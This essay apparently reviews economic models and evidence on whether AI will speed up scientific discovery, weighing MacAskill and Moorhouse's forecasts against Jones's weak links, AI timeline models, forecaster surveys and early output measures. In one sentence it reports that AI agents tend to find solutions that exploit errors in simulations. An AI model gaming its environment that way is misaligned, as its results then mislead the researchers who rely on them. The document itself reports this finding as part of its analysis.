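One is a logarithmic law, an idea they credit to Phil Trammell. AI researchers first take on the work that they can do in parallel. Eventually almost nothing useful remains for extra researchers, and progress has to wait for experiments that must happen one after another. The growth rate of technology then rises with the logarithm of effort:

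$$g_A = \theta \ln R$$

Here θ is a constant, and MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the units of *R* so that a 1 per cent rise in effort initially raises growth by 0.75 per cent, as before. Multiplying effort by 10 million then raises growth 13-fold. They call this close enough to tenfold that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". The law weakens their forecast further, because growth is 13 times as fast only at the end of the decade. The average is about seven times the old rate, so the decade brings 70 years of progress. If ideas also become harder to find, with β at 2.4, the total drops to 38 years.

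The other possibility is a shortage of physical inputs, such as laboratory equipment and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse weight research effort as 70 per cent thinking and 30 per cent physical inputs, based on how US research spending divides between labour and other costs. They set the elasticity of substitution σ at one, so enough thinking can always compensate for a shortage of equipment. Jones and Tonetti's work on past automation suggests a much lower value. The table shows how much the value of σ matters if physical inputs don't grow.

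| Assumption | Years of ordinary progress in a decade |
|---|---|
| Only thinking matters | 280 |
| Physical inputs fixed, σ = 1 | 170 |
| Logarithmic law, ideas no harder to find | 70 |
| Logarithmic law, β = 2.4 | 38 |
| Physical inputs fixed, σ = 0.5 | at most 18 |
| Physical inputs fixed, σ = 0 | 9 |

At σ = 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers couldn't raise total effort more than 3.3-fold. At σ = 0, they add nothing, and the decade brings slightly less than ten years of progress because the laboratories don't grow while ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical limits by requiring ten times more growth in cognitive effort. That is more than enough at σ = 1, but at σ = 0.5 no amount of cognitive effort can make up for the physical limits.

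They reply that physical inputs wouldn't stay fixed. AI could manage people who run experiments, and robots could later do the work. It would also be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the most informative experiments, and simulations could replace some experiments.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, are more doubtful about simulation. They think it is valuable for filtering ideas, but point out that simulations often approximate reality crudely and that AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit the errors. Old data shows what happened under past conditions, so it can't reliably predict the effect of doing something new. In medicine, the supply of trial volunteers is limited, and AI could worsen the shortage by designing treatments for ever narrower groups of patients,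 which would leave each trial with fewer people to recruit from.

Costs can also rise. Tomašev and colleagues cite the finding that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years, despite better computational design. But the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so physical work doesn't have to stay expensive. Like Agrawal and colleagues, they expect progress to differ greatly between fields.

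### What separates this from Jones's forecast

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that AI may be the most transformative technology of the modern era and that automating intelligence could raise economic growth. But US growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and he expects "weak links", the tasks that remain hard to automate, to slow any acceleration. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion. Conversable Economist (2026) concludes from his essay that AI's effects on growth will be modest for at least a decade or two. According to Coey, Jones and Tonetti's calculations put output just 4 per cent higher by 2040.

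Some of this disagreement is only about timing. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe what happens after AI matches human researchers at almost all cognitive work, while Jones forecasts modest growth before machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Both could be right if growth stays modest until the 2040s and then accelerates sharply.

The remaining disagreement is about how to combine progress across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress depends on the average field, so a century's worth of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine and particle physics made none. Suppose technology improves a thousandfold in half of all fields and not at all in the other half. If overall progress depends on the average of the growth rates, technology improves 32-fold overall, equal to about 280 years of ordinary progress. If people need the output of both halves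 and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, it only doubles, equal to 55 years of ordinary progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that average rates of progress don't translate directly into economy-wide productivity, because a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive. Their argument works better for knowledge than for living standards. A thousandfold improvement in half of all fields would be a scientific revolution even if incomes only doubled. But they measure their century of progress in total factor productivity, and Jones's objection is strong on that measure.

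Jones adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers forward. Research succeeds only if every essential step works, but an attacker with superhuman software skills needs to break only one link, such as the security of a virology laboratory.

### Coding, taste and the date of automation

Neither calculation predicts when AI will reach parity. Forecasters have built separate models for that, most of which cover AI research itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

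The model divides research effort into two parts that multiply each other:

$$R = \text{research taste} \times \text{experiment throughput}$$

Throughput is the number of useful experiments a laboratory completes. Automating coding raises it, but a fixed supply of computers eventually limits the gain. Research taste is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. If a laboratory with better taste learns twice as much from each experiment, it makes twice the progress with the same computers.

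Taste could therefore sustain acceleration even when throughput stops growing. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes AI's research taste 30 per cent better, which is 0.38 of a doubling. If β is 0.3, taste improves faster than problems get harder, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 5 per cent less time than the last. If β is 0.5, each takes about 9 per cent longer. With parameter values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, taste alone sustains acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations. The median simulation takes five years to get from full automation of coding to superintelligence, but Lifland expects about two, so the forecast dates depend a lot on judgment.

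The Project's previous models, made for its *AI 2027* scenario, forecast full coding automation three to five years earlier than the newer model does. Much of the change comes from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* described the newer model's fast timeline as reaching superintelligence by about mid-2031.

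METR's alternative to the AI Futures model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and leaves out both full coding automation and superhuman taste. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development by late 2032. In most simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. The two models' similar dates show that a forecast of rapid automation doesn't need assumptions about research taste. They aren't independent confirmation, though, because METR based its model on the AI Futures one.

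### What forecasters expect

People asked for probabilities have tended to be more cautious. In a 2025 METR pilot study, forecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives a 57 per cent chance of at least three years' progress in one year after full automation. If a tripling can't happen without full automation, these figures imply a roughly 14 to 35 per cent chance of full automation by 2029.

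In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel forecast when artificial general intelligence will arrive, assuming it does so this century. The median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, expects it in 2047. The definition requires AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI could transform AI research long before it met that standard in, say, law. The institute has also found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

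The panel's definition is fairly close to what MacAskill and Moorhouse mean by parity. If AI meets it in 2050, their fast decade falls in the 2050s, but if the AI Futures Project is right, most of that decade could be over by 2041. The dates differ because the forecasts of AI capability differ, and the models of discovery can't show which forecast is right.

### Output without discovery

The closest thing to evidence that science has already sped up comes from fields where a computer can check the result. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps of each other. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known network for each of 126 combinations of those limits.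 Between January and early October 2026, people using the table logged 192 new records, which changed 80 of the 126 entries.

Kortum's arithmetic suggests how much extra search this might represent. If every network were a random draw from an unchanging pool, 192 records across 126 entries would mean the total number of draws had grown about 4.6-fold in nine months. Better search methods could produce the same records with far fewer draws. DeBardeleben cautions that older records are incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was responsible. The count also doesn't measure how much larger the new networks are.

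OpenAI's mathematical release in October 2026 is bigger but harder to interpret. It contains 722 manuscripts. DeBardeleben says OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and grouped the resulting manuscripts into 372 families of results, so the release looks almost twice as large when counted by manuscript as by family. Many of the proofs have a version in Lean, which means a computer has checked the reasoning. The check doesn't establish whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians cared about, or whether the answer is useful. OpenAI says the results without Lean versions may contain errors.

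Those results need human reviewers. If one mathematician took a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 14 years. The Erdős problems that the release helped solve are better evidence of discovery than the number of manuscripts, because people had chosen those problems in advance.

The gap between activity and results is easier to measure in software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. These figures would fit together if writing code used to take about 36 per cent of the work behind a release, AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else took as long as before. They found no corresponding rise in downloads, so even the 30 per cent may overstate how much more useful software people got.

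Laboratories' own figures have the same problem. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If a day of agent work were worth as much as a day of human work, total research effort would be about four times what people supplied alone. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but it calls the measurements preliminary. Extra computing power may also explain part of the rise.

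For science as a whole, the best evidence so far is also about papers. Hao and colleagues found that AI use is associated with more publications but a narrower range of topics. DeBardeleben describes a small-scale version of this in an experiment by Pal and colleagues, who ran an automated idea generator for as many as 2,000 rounds. The number of distinct concepts kept growing, so a count of them would have shown steady progress throughout. But after a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the system further from its starting point, though it was still finding connections between ideas it already had.

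Counting outputs can greatly exaggerate scientific progress, as AlphaFold shows. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods, at their current rate, would have needed 80 years to produce the protein structures AlphaFold predicted in one year. By that measure, structural biology has already made most of a century's progress, but drug development hasn't advanced by 80 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that experiments reveal details essential to how drugs work that AlphaFold's predictions leave out.

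### What would count as acceleration

A convincing test of whether AI has sped up science would take a measure of technology that predates the AI tools, such as crop yields, solar cell efficiency or years of life saved, and measure whether its growth rate has risen. More research effort isn't enough to show acceleration, since research on chips grew 18-fold while their rate of improvement stayed the same. Science can also speed up even if each unit of effort achieves less. If machines supply a hundred times the effort and technology improves ten times as fast, research productivity has fallen by nine-tenths.

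Research effort has to keep rising for faster technology growth to last. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's parameters, a one-off tenfold increase in effort would lift growth from 1.25 to 7 per cent a year. If effort then stayed constant, growth would fall by half within six years. Observers with only two or three years of data could easily mistake the temporary increase for a permanent one.

Economic statistics would reveal a huge acceleration sooner than a modest one. Suppose measured productivity growth typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points in a given year. A tenfold acceleration, from 1.25 to 12.5 per cent, would be obvious in the first year. A doubling to 2.5 per cent would take about six years to distinguish from chance, and longer if new discoveries took time to reach factories and hospitals.

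Lists of open problems can give an earlier signal if people choose the problems before anyone tries to solve them with AI, and keep count of the failures. A comparable list for laboratory sciences could name materials or treatments that researchers want and specify in advance what experimental result would count as success. A rise in the number of tested successes per year would be evidence of faster discovery, but a longer list of candidates would not.
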